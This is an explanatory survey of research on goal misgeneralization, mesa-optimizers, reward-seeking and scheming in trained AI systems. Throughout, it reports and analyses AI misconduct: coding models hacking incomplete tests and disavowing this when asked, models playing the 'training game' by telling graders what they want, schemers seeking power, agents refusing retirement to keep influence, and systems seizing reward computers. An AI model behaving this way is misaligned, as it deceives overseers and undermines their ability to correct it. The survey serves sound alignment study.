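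Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that the favorable cases require narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They are right that independence is a demanding assumption, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it fails in practice. Their claim that the strong form is plausibly the default is less well supported, because the proofs show only that ruinous errors are possible, not how likely they are.

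Gao and colleagues predicted part of a curve before measuring it, which counts against the idea that breaking points are always unknowable. They could do so only because they had a true judge at every step, and they doubted that their formulas would hold for more capable models. Developers without such a judge are closer to the situation Maier and colleagues describe.

These experiments don't test the view that measuring changes what people want, because the true judge's preferences stayed fixed. The trained system is also treated as something that moves toward whatever earns a high score, and the results don't establish what it is aiming at or whether it would pursue the same thing in situations it wasn't trained on.

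## The view that trained systems acquire proxy goals of their own

Even a reward that measures the goal perfectly can produce a system that pursues a proxy, like the warehouse robot that headed for green doors. Some AI researchers expect this to happen often.

### An objective that nobody wrote

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave an influential account of how trained systems could acquire proxy goals of their own. Training searches through possible settings of a system's internal connections for ones that score well on what the paper calls the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. A search can produce something that does no searching itself, such as a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person looked for a shape that would do so.

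A trained system might predict the results of several plans and pick the one that does best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, which is used to score the system in training, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good scores. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the designers' goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

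Training selects systems for what they do, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same actions. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the light earns a reward. A system that tries to maximize button presses and one that tries to maximize light will both press the button constantly. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but both systems still get the same score.

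Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how a mesa-objective can be a proxy for the base objective. Suppose the robot's mesa-objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Clean floors are a side effect of sweeping, so it does well in training. If it later finds that it can scatter the dust, it will do so and sweep the floor again. Doing this fifty times on the same floor would add fifty sweeps to its total but leave at most one clean floor.

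A different robot might aim to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, with cleaning the floor only an instrumental goal. It also does well in training, where most of the dust is on the floor, but in a home with potted plants it may find that soil fills the vacuum faster. A robot that aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence might also clean diligently while it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and stop once it learns more physics.

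There are two main reasons to expect proxies like these. First, if many different objectives fit the training situations, most of those that do well there will be wrong somewhere else. Second, proxies save computation, as piece values do in chess. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. Unlike a chess program, which drops its piece values when it finds checkmate, a mesa-optimizer has no further standard that could overrule its proxy.

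### The comparison with evolution

Researchers often support this view with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that passed on their genes, but the humans it produced care about food, company and sex and rarely about the frequency of their genes, and some decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and they point out some differences. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while a training algorithm adjusts a network's connections directly. Early humans also couldn't have discovered genes from anything they saw or heard, so they would have needed an inborn model of genes to care about them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Evolution does show that selecting for one thing can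 produce a creature that pursues others, but it is a single example and doesn't establish how often training does the same.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After the agent had trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

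An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects is a poor guide to its aim. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

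The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. The fix is easy for someone who knows what to vary. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end.

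To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Its training also used a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which depended on the coin.

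In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the proportions. With ten keys and five chests, for example, the agent needed only half the keys, but it treated collecting them as an end in itself and went out of its way to gather all ten before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying.

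Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed, collecting repeated penalties, although it could see its past rewards and had never been rewarded just for following. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, whereas it only got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

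This is why researchers distinguish a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making a system better at predicting the results of its actions would usually make it less clumsy in new situations. But if the system evaluates those results by a biased standard, this may only help it do the wrong thing more competently.

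These are all early demonstrations with small agents in simple worlds. Shah and colleagues found the misleading partner case in an existing system, but they designed many of their other examples to produce the failure. They acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence about how likely the failure is in practice.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the failure formally. Let U be the goal that training rewards and V some other goal. The training situations are ambiguous between them if, in every one of those situations,

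the best policies for U = the best policies for V

In CoinRun, U could be getting the coin and V reaching the right-hand end. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it meets two conditions:

- In the training situations, it behaves as well as possible according to U.
- In some new situations, it behaves as well as possible according to V and very badly according to U.

They then prove that training may produce a system that pursues a goal V instead of U in new situations. The proof assumes that training could produce any of the systems that score perfectly in the training situations, and that those situations don't distinguish U from V, although the two goals diverge badly elsewhere. A system that pursues V in new situations can still score perfectly in training, so nothing rules it out. This holds even when all the rewards in training are correct.

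The result shows what is possible, but not how probable it is. It assumes that training doesn't favor any system with a perfect score over another, but real training algorithms do. The definition also requires the proxy to match the goal perfectly throughout training, which the experiments suggest is unnecessary. A single level with the coin in the middle would remove the ambiguity in CoinRun, but one level in 100,000 might hardly affect what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, always lay in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the corner was no longer a perfect proxy, but agents kept using it until the region was quite large.

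In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which of several possible goals an agent is likely to learn. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Afterward, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

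Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to follow therefore seems to depend on details of the task and the network.

Features from the first round of training also kept some of their attraction after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the rewarded object until their sum reaches a target. Suppose every feature starts at 0, all are equally easy to learn, and the target is 4:

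| Feature values | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A red ring is already worth 2 when the second round begins, because it is red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. If the agent then has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, it will prefer the cross, which it values at 2, to the ring, which it values at 1, even though its most recent training was on rings. In the model, when it picks one of the two, it picks the cross about 73% of the time.

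Brown and Young's fitted model predicted agents' choices well, even when they fitted it only to agents with one round of training and tested it on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network and one kind of task.

### Keys with nothing to open

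Language models can show a similar attraction to things that are usually useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on small grids written as text. They instructed the model to reach a goal square and explained the symbols for keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

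The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of attempts. About 97% of its moves were the best available, and three-quarters of the others took it toward the key. Some of those might have been ordinary mistakes in that direction. Stronger evidence comes from a test on a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. A model with no preference would have taken each route about half the time.

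Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training data. The model also reached the goal only slightly less often on the grid with the useless key (71.4% of attempts) than on the same grid without it (75.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

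### Whether a language model already knows the goal

The CoinRun agents started with random connections and no information about coins. A language model's training text describes thousands of games and what people usually want when they ask for something. The model may therefore represent the intended goal before it receives any reward, and training with rewards might only need to strengthen that representation.

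*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why a proxy's initial share of a model's behavior could matter. The paper treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each one. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward fall out of use. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead. Suppose the intended policy starts with 60% and a proxy that earns the same reward starts with 20%, while the rest earn nothing. The ratio of the intended policy to the proxy starts at 3 to 1 and grows. If the two starting shares were reversed, training would increase the proxy's lead instead.

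The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that training is indifferent between goals, but a weaker reason to think that a model will pursue the intended goal, because a model can know what someone wants without acting on it. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI system that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the system knows that she would rather have video calls, but it keeps booking tables and even misleads her about the risk of infection.

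Shah and colleagues also report a real case with Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They gave it ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the computer had to ask for. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8, although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. It may just have copied the pattern of the examples, and it is much older and weaker than current models. GPT-OSS-20B was also given its goal in the instructions and nearly always reached it, yet it was drawn to useless keys. Experiments that train language models on coding tasks with flawed rewards test the objection more directly.

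### Whether "goal" is the right word

Calling "move right" a goal may suggest more than the evidence supports. The agent might only have learned a tendency to press the right arrow key and jump over things, without representing any outcome to bring about.

Barzdukas and colleagues found that rewarding a language model for its answers to one kind of question can change how it answers another. They first trained a small model on sample answers from two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "A" correctly and refuses those labeled "B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only questions labeled "A", and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled "A" and fell from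 40% to zero on those labeled "B".

The model may have failed on questions labeled "B" because the reward favored Alice's responses, which include refusing those questions. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model had acquired the goal of failing on them. The experiment shows that training can produce competent, selective and harmful behavior without creating a new aim, but ordinary training may not work this way, because the researchers deliberately put both characters into the model.

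Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior. Under their definition, a system has a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues require more. A mesa-optimizer must search through possibilities, so two systems may behave identically even though only one is a mesa-optimizer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a broader view of internal goals, which includes learned representations that play a similar role without an explicit search.

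Some findings are better described in terms of goals than as a list of separate responses. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, based on the agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, and nothing in training had required this consistency. But a consistent ranking could also come from how closely each object resembles the one that earned rewards, without any planning.

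Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and the reconstructions were rough. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often trying to reach the goal using an inaccurate map. But altering the activity in a single layer didn't change the model's choices. The researchers had to alter all the layers at once, so it is unclear how the model used the map.

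Whether an agent has only a learned tendency or searches for ways to reach a goal matters most for predicting what a more capable system would do. If someone blocked the corridor to the right, an agent that had only learned to move right might keep walking into the barrier. An agent that searched for ways to reach the right-hand end might find a route it never saw in training, and it would find more such routes as its planning improved. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate this kind of search, so the CoinRun agent is evidence of a learned proxy but not of a mesa-optimizer.

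## Whether trained systems aim at the reward or keep habits that earned it

The CoinRun agent saw only a game screen, so it could hardly have learned that a training algorithm was rewarding it. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives any rewards. It could therefore come to pursue the reward rather than the intended goal or a correlate, such as the end of the level in CoinRun. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

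### Reward as a source of habits

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner challenged the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not they had anything to do with reward. For example, someone might go out for pizza because the shop is nearby and it will be fun to see friends. When the pizza tastes good, the brain's reward makes those thoughts and decisions more likely on similar occasions. The person gains a stronger habit of going out for pizza with friends, but no particular desire for the brain signal. That desire would have grown if they had gone out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

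Turner considers an AI system that puts trash in a can while a trainer presses a button to reward it. When the reward arrives, the system has been processing the trash in front of it, so training strengthens its tendency to grab trash when it sees some. It may later work out that the button changes its own behavior, but if it wants the trash put away, it should leave the button alone. Pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and a system that cared about the button would leave trash on the floor.

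Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that aim at reward, citing human evolution as a counterexample. Selection also favors systems that pursue whatever reliably accompanies reward, such as the warehouse robot's green door.

Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as very thorough exploration, because real learners never try most of the things they could do. A person who learned under those conditions would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, because it is so rewarding.

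His argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system would develop other aims before it had a concept of reward, but language models have that concept from the start, so training could strengthen any reasoning they do about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. He would count a system as seeking reward only if it reliably chose getting the reward over finishing the task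 when it could have only one. By that standard, a model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests might just have a habit of passing tests.

### Why a system that understands its training might seek reward

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on many difficult tasks and uses human judgments as rewards. Alex comes to understand that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its graders tend to like, which Cotra calls situational awareness. Graders make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by telling them what they already believe than by telling them the truth. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, it would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth moves around the Sun.

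Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behavior look as good as possible to its graders, and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that would earn more reward. Suppose honesty and this strategy earn the same reward on 990 of 1,000 training tasks, and the graders make an exploitable mistake on the other ten. The strategy then earns more overall. Even if the company finds and corrects all ten mistakes, honesty earns only as much as the strategy, so the rewards still don't favor honesty.

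This shows that honesty wouldn't maximize a flawed reward, but it doesn't show that training will find the strategy that does. Some researchers have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy for a network to learn. She thinks it is risky to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but weak in the specific way that would keep the model honest. She also allows that Alex might not want reward, and might instead have a complicated mixture of drives that all led to good scores early in training.

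Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the strategy of playing the training game from the motive behind it. He compares a system that plays this game to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer might simply love good reviews, or might want them in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. Similarly, a system might value reward for its own sake or seek it as a means to another goal. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it seeks reward to gain power later for itself or other AI systems.

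A third engineer might care about the widgets and never think about the reviews. Carlsmith uses the term "training saint" for a system that directly pursues what the reward specifies, such as collecting gold coins if that earns the reward. A system can also pursue something else that happened to earn reward, as the CoinRun agent did, without aiming at the reward itself.

"Reward" is ambiguous here. A coffee-making robot might want its sensors to show good coffee, its grader to approve, or a computer to record a high number. Carlsmith treats these as one motive because they almost always occur together in training, but they could lead to different behavior if someone tampered with the sensors.

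He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks. He calls the number a gut judgment. It covers only scheming, not the chance that a system values reward for its own sake.

### Following the causes of selection

Turner starts from what reward does inside a system, and Cotra from which strategies earn the most reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combined these ideas in their behavioral selection model of December 2025. They picture a trained system as a collection of computations that each make some actions more likely. Training gives more influence to computations that lead to rewarded behavior. A motive is a computation that favors actions the system expects to bring about a particular result.

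Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The model traces a chain of causes:

- The agent's actions determine how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
- The tests and the score add up to the reward.
- A higher reward strengthens the computations behind the actions, so they have more influence after developers deploy the agent.
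- That influence has further consequences, such as giving the agent money or power.

One can judge how well a motive would survive training by working out which actions it would lead to and how much influence those actions would bring it.

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which mistakenly demands a wrong answer, and the reward model gives up to 5 points and likes confident reports. A correct program with a candid report might pass nine tests and score 3. An agent could instead special-case the faulty test and write a confident report:

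| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give the user correct code and a candid report | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Power long after training | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| To pass every test and to sound confident | 10 | 5 | 15 |

An agent that wants a high reward is a fitness-seeker in Mallen and Shlegeris's terms. Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. The agent that wants power is a schemer, because it wants a later consequence of that influence. The agent in the last row has a patchwork of narrower motives, neither of which requires thinking about training. The patchwork could also include fixed habits that apply only to certain kinds of task.

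These three agents behave identically on this task, so they earn the same reward. The agent that wants to serve the user earns less, but it could earn as much as the others if the developers fixed the faulty test and the reward model stopped favoring confidence.

A motive can also survive training because what the agent wants shares a cause with reward. An agent that wants high numbers in the log files will do well in training if it raises them by passing tests, because passing tests also raises its reward. But if it finds a way to edit the logs without changing its reward, training will not reinforce the edits. Whether the motive survives therefore depends on what the agent can do.

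Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real systems to maximize reward perfectly. Many systems probably finish training without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Developers also inspect systems before deploying them, which may remove some motives that training rewarded. Mallen has since emphasized that their model omits the possibility that a system might change its aims by thinking about them, which could matter more than anything the model includes.

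### Reward, return and influence

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen's follow-up for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes several things a fitness-seeker could want. One is a high reward on the current episode, here meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate reward for checking it, the writing and the checking are different episodes, even in the same conversation.

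Another possibility is a high return on each action. In basic reinforcement learning, the return determines how strongly training reinforces the action taken at time t:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, as in reward shaping. An action's return includes its own reward and the discounted rewards that come after it, but not the rewards that came before. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for its plan, 0 for its code and 10 for its final report, and γ is 0.9. The return is 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1 for the plan, 0 + 9 = 9 for the code and 10 for the report.

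If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action's return equals that reward. A system that aims at return then behaves like one that aims at reward on the episode. Developers can separate the two by adding approval for particular actions to the return, such as 3 for any plan that is easy to understand. With γ at 1, a clear plan that leads to a final reward of 6 then has a return of 9, and an obscure plan that leads to 8 has a return of 8. A system that aims at the final reward chooses the obscure plan, but training reinforces the clear one more.

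A system that cares only about return on the current action might be less dangerous, since a single action can rarely accomplish anything drastic. But Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because the system might still cooperate with itself from one action to the next.

A fitness-seeker might also want influence in deployment, even if that means giving up reward. Suppose developers offer a coding agent a huge reward for deleting a user's files but warn that they will retire any model that accepts, and the agent believes them. An agent that wants reward on the current episode accepts, while one that wants influence refuses so that it can remain in use. A schemer would probably refuse too, since it expects to need that influence later. If the developers keep only the models that refuse, they may be left with agents whose motives are harder to detect.

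Redwood Research distinguishes influence-seeking from scheming, which it resembles, mainly by time scale. The typical influence-seeker cares about getting through the current round of selection or staying in use during deployment, while a schemer may plan decades ahead. The boundary is blurry, and *Fitness-Seekers* warns that real systems will probably have mixed motives.

### Simplicity, generality and the starting mix

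When several motives earn the same reward, other factors determine which one a system ends up with. A set of habits is quick to use because it requires no reasoning about graders. But when training introduces a new kind of task, the existing habits may not work on it. A system that already has some tendency to work out what would earn reward can apply it to the new task, and training then strengthens that tendency. Habits may still be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, since the system could learn one narrow motive for each.

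Schemers and fitness-seekers can both apply a single goal to every task, but a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its long-term aim and check whether something else would serve it better. Redwood Research suggests that if the answer in training is always to pursue the reward, the schemer may lose this extra reasoning and become a fitness-seeker.

Almost any ambitious long-term goal could lead to scheming, so there are far more ways to be a schemer than not to be one. Carlsmith takes this seriously but warns against relying on the count alone. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that fits training, 100 training updates could overcome those odds if each ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage from having so many simple goals to choose from.

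*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about generality into a toy model. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skill, meaning habits suited to that task. The average reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, a is their average reward, and b is the average reward of the others. If p is 0.01, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, the average reward is 0.502. Training raises p because reasoning about reward works better. But the system also gets better at whatever it practices, and here it uses local skill 99% of the time. If b catches up with a while p is still small, reward-seeking loses its advantage and may remain rare.

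On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over local skill if it starts out more effective and local skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win with no initial advantage if it improves fast enough. If reasoning about reward carries over between tasks better than local skill does, adding tasks usually helps reward-seeking. Learning to fix a spreadsheet may not help a model write a sonnet, but learning to guess what a grader wants might help with both. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more widely than any skill specific to one task.

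The model predicts a critical diversity, the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins. This number rises as the starting share of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For example, if a tenfold drop in the starting share doubled the number of tasks required, a hundredfold drop would quadruple it. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, where starting skill and similarity varied across tasks.

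These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help when the system is also thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* calls this assumption "probably pretty unrealistic" and proposes experiments to measure the quantities involved. A commenter objected that the model should include a penalty for reasoning about reward. Arithmetic also transfers between many tasks, so varied training might strengthen honest general skills like it instead of reward-seeking. The model gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking from varied training, but not an estimate of how much occurs in current AI systems.

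Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) examines how much the starting mix matters. In one example, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and earn 0.8 on average, a hack always earns 1, and failure earns 0. Each round of training changes the system's preference for an option in proportion to

(its current share) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8, hacking earns 1 and failure earns 0. The push toward a behavior is its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average. If the system works honestly 50% of the time, hacks 5% of the time and otherwise fails, the average reward is 0.45. The push toward honest work is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, while the push toward hacking is only 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, so honest work spreads first. But once the system works honestly 99% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, the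 average is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, so its push is about −0.002, while the push toward hacking is about +0.002, and with enough further training hacking takes over.

In this model, a good start can therefore delay hacking but not prevent it, unless training ends first or the system never tries the hack. When two motives earn exactly the same reward, the starting mix matters more, and the more common motive increases its lead, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of policies. Geodesic simulated three systems with different starting mixes of a good motive and a bad one. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the one that began with more of the good motive behaved well in new situations.

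### When the grader changes or disappears

Suppose a company tells its coding agent that a new grader will give top scores to programs under 50 lines, even if they fail some tests. An agent that wants reward and believes this would start writing short programs before it had earned anything under the new rule. An agent with a habit of passing tests, as Turner describes, would keep passing them until new rewards changed the habit. If the company changed the grader without telling anyone, both agents would carry on as before until the new scores began to affect them.

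An immediate switch wouldn't prove that the agent wants reward. A schemer would also switch if it thought a high score would help it later. An agent that wants to help might switch too, if it took the announcement as a sign of what the company wants. Redwood Research also describes a hybrid, a system that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would mostly act like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. An experiment that changes a model's beliefs about its grader is therefore more informative if the grader's preference clearly conflicts with the user's request.

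If there is no grader, a habit should continue as long as the situation resembles training. A schemer would behave well only while it thought that misbehaving could still reduce its influence. A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict. Redwood Research describes two kinds. One always acts as though it might be in training, however strong the evidence against this. The other gives the desire for reward less weight as training seems less likely. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in training, that desire gets a twentieth of its usual weight, and its other motives, which could be good or bad, have more effect.

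Training somewhat favors systems that always act as though reward is possible, because a system that mistook training for deployment might perform worse and lose reward. This advantage would be small if the system never assigned as high a probability to being deployed during training as it does after deployment. Training may also have no clear end, because developers may keep training a model after they release it.

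Cotra is more worried about a grader who is still present but has lost control. If Alex wants reward and becomes powerful enough, it could get more reward by seizing the computers that record it than by pleasing the people who assign it. She sees this as Alex doing what it learned to do, with more options. In Turner's view, a system that wants trash put away has no use for high numbers on a computer. But his colleague Quintin Pope has said that such a system might still want to control the reward button so that no one could use it to change the system's values.

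## What language models trained on flawed rewards have been found to pursue

Researchers can test these theories by training a language model on a reward they know to be flawed. Coding suits such experiments because researchers can train the model on an incomplete set of tests and use a fuller set to measure how well it achieves the goal.

### What a coding model learned before it cheated

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on about 3,200 programming problems. They rewarded each program according to the fraction of tests it passed, but the test set was incomplete and had three known loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers also ran a complete set of tests, but didn't use the results in training.

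The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12. Gao and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall with reward models. By the end of training, about 65% of the programs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues wanted to know what the model had learned before this happened, so they measured three abilities:

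- judging whether a program really solves the problem
- predicting whether a limited set of tests would accept it
- explaining how it could pass those tests without solving the problem

Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same problems and programs and asked it a question about each ability. Two other language models scored its answers. The abilities emerged in the order listed, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, in which at least a quarter of new programs were hacks, began at about step 164.

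The abilities also helped to predict later cheating. The researchers calculated the share of a fixed set of hacked programs for which the model showed all three abilities. Versions of the model that scored high on this measure but hacked less than 5% of the time had an average hack rate of 37% 20 steps later. Versions that scored low but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time averaged only 25% after the same number of steps.

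The model's assessment of the hacked programs changed too. At step 40, it described 82% of them as correct and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. In one example, it wrote that its program would pass the tests without solving the problem, then submitted it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behavior in commercial models, which exploited bugs in the scoring code but disavowed such cheating when asked. Misunderstanding the task can't explain these cases.

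A model can have the abilities needed to cheat without tending to cheat, since a good software tester needs all three. In a comparison of several models, one version of Meta's Llama 3 had the highest ability score but hacked less than the others similarly trained to follow instructions. The abilities still seem to contribute to cheating. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the matching patterns in the main model's internal activity, its hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Its accuracy on ordinary coding barely changed, but it produced more programs that failed even the incomplete tests.

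Other models have been slower to learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In experiments that trained models on examples instead of rewards, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

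### What happened when the tests changed

At about step 180, when 40% of the programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. They didn't tell the copies about the change.

| New reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Incomplete tests with two of the three loopholes closed | Cheating moved to the remaining loophole, which 49% to 61% of programs used after 60 steps |
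| Complete tests | The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original tests | The hack rate returned to 25% within 22 steps of the switch back |
| Random numbers | The hack rate fell to between 4% and 7% |

Training on the complete tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the model could still explain how to cheat, and its ability score stayed almost unchanged at about 0.73. Only random rewards lowered the score, to about 0.15.

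Beigi and colleagues point out that cheating returned more than seven times as fast as it had first developed. Knowledge of the tests could explain this, but a dormant habit could explain it equally well, since the retrained model had recently used the loopholes in 40% of its programs, while the original model had to discover them.

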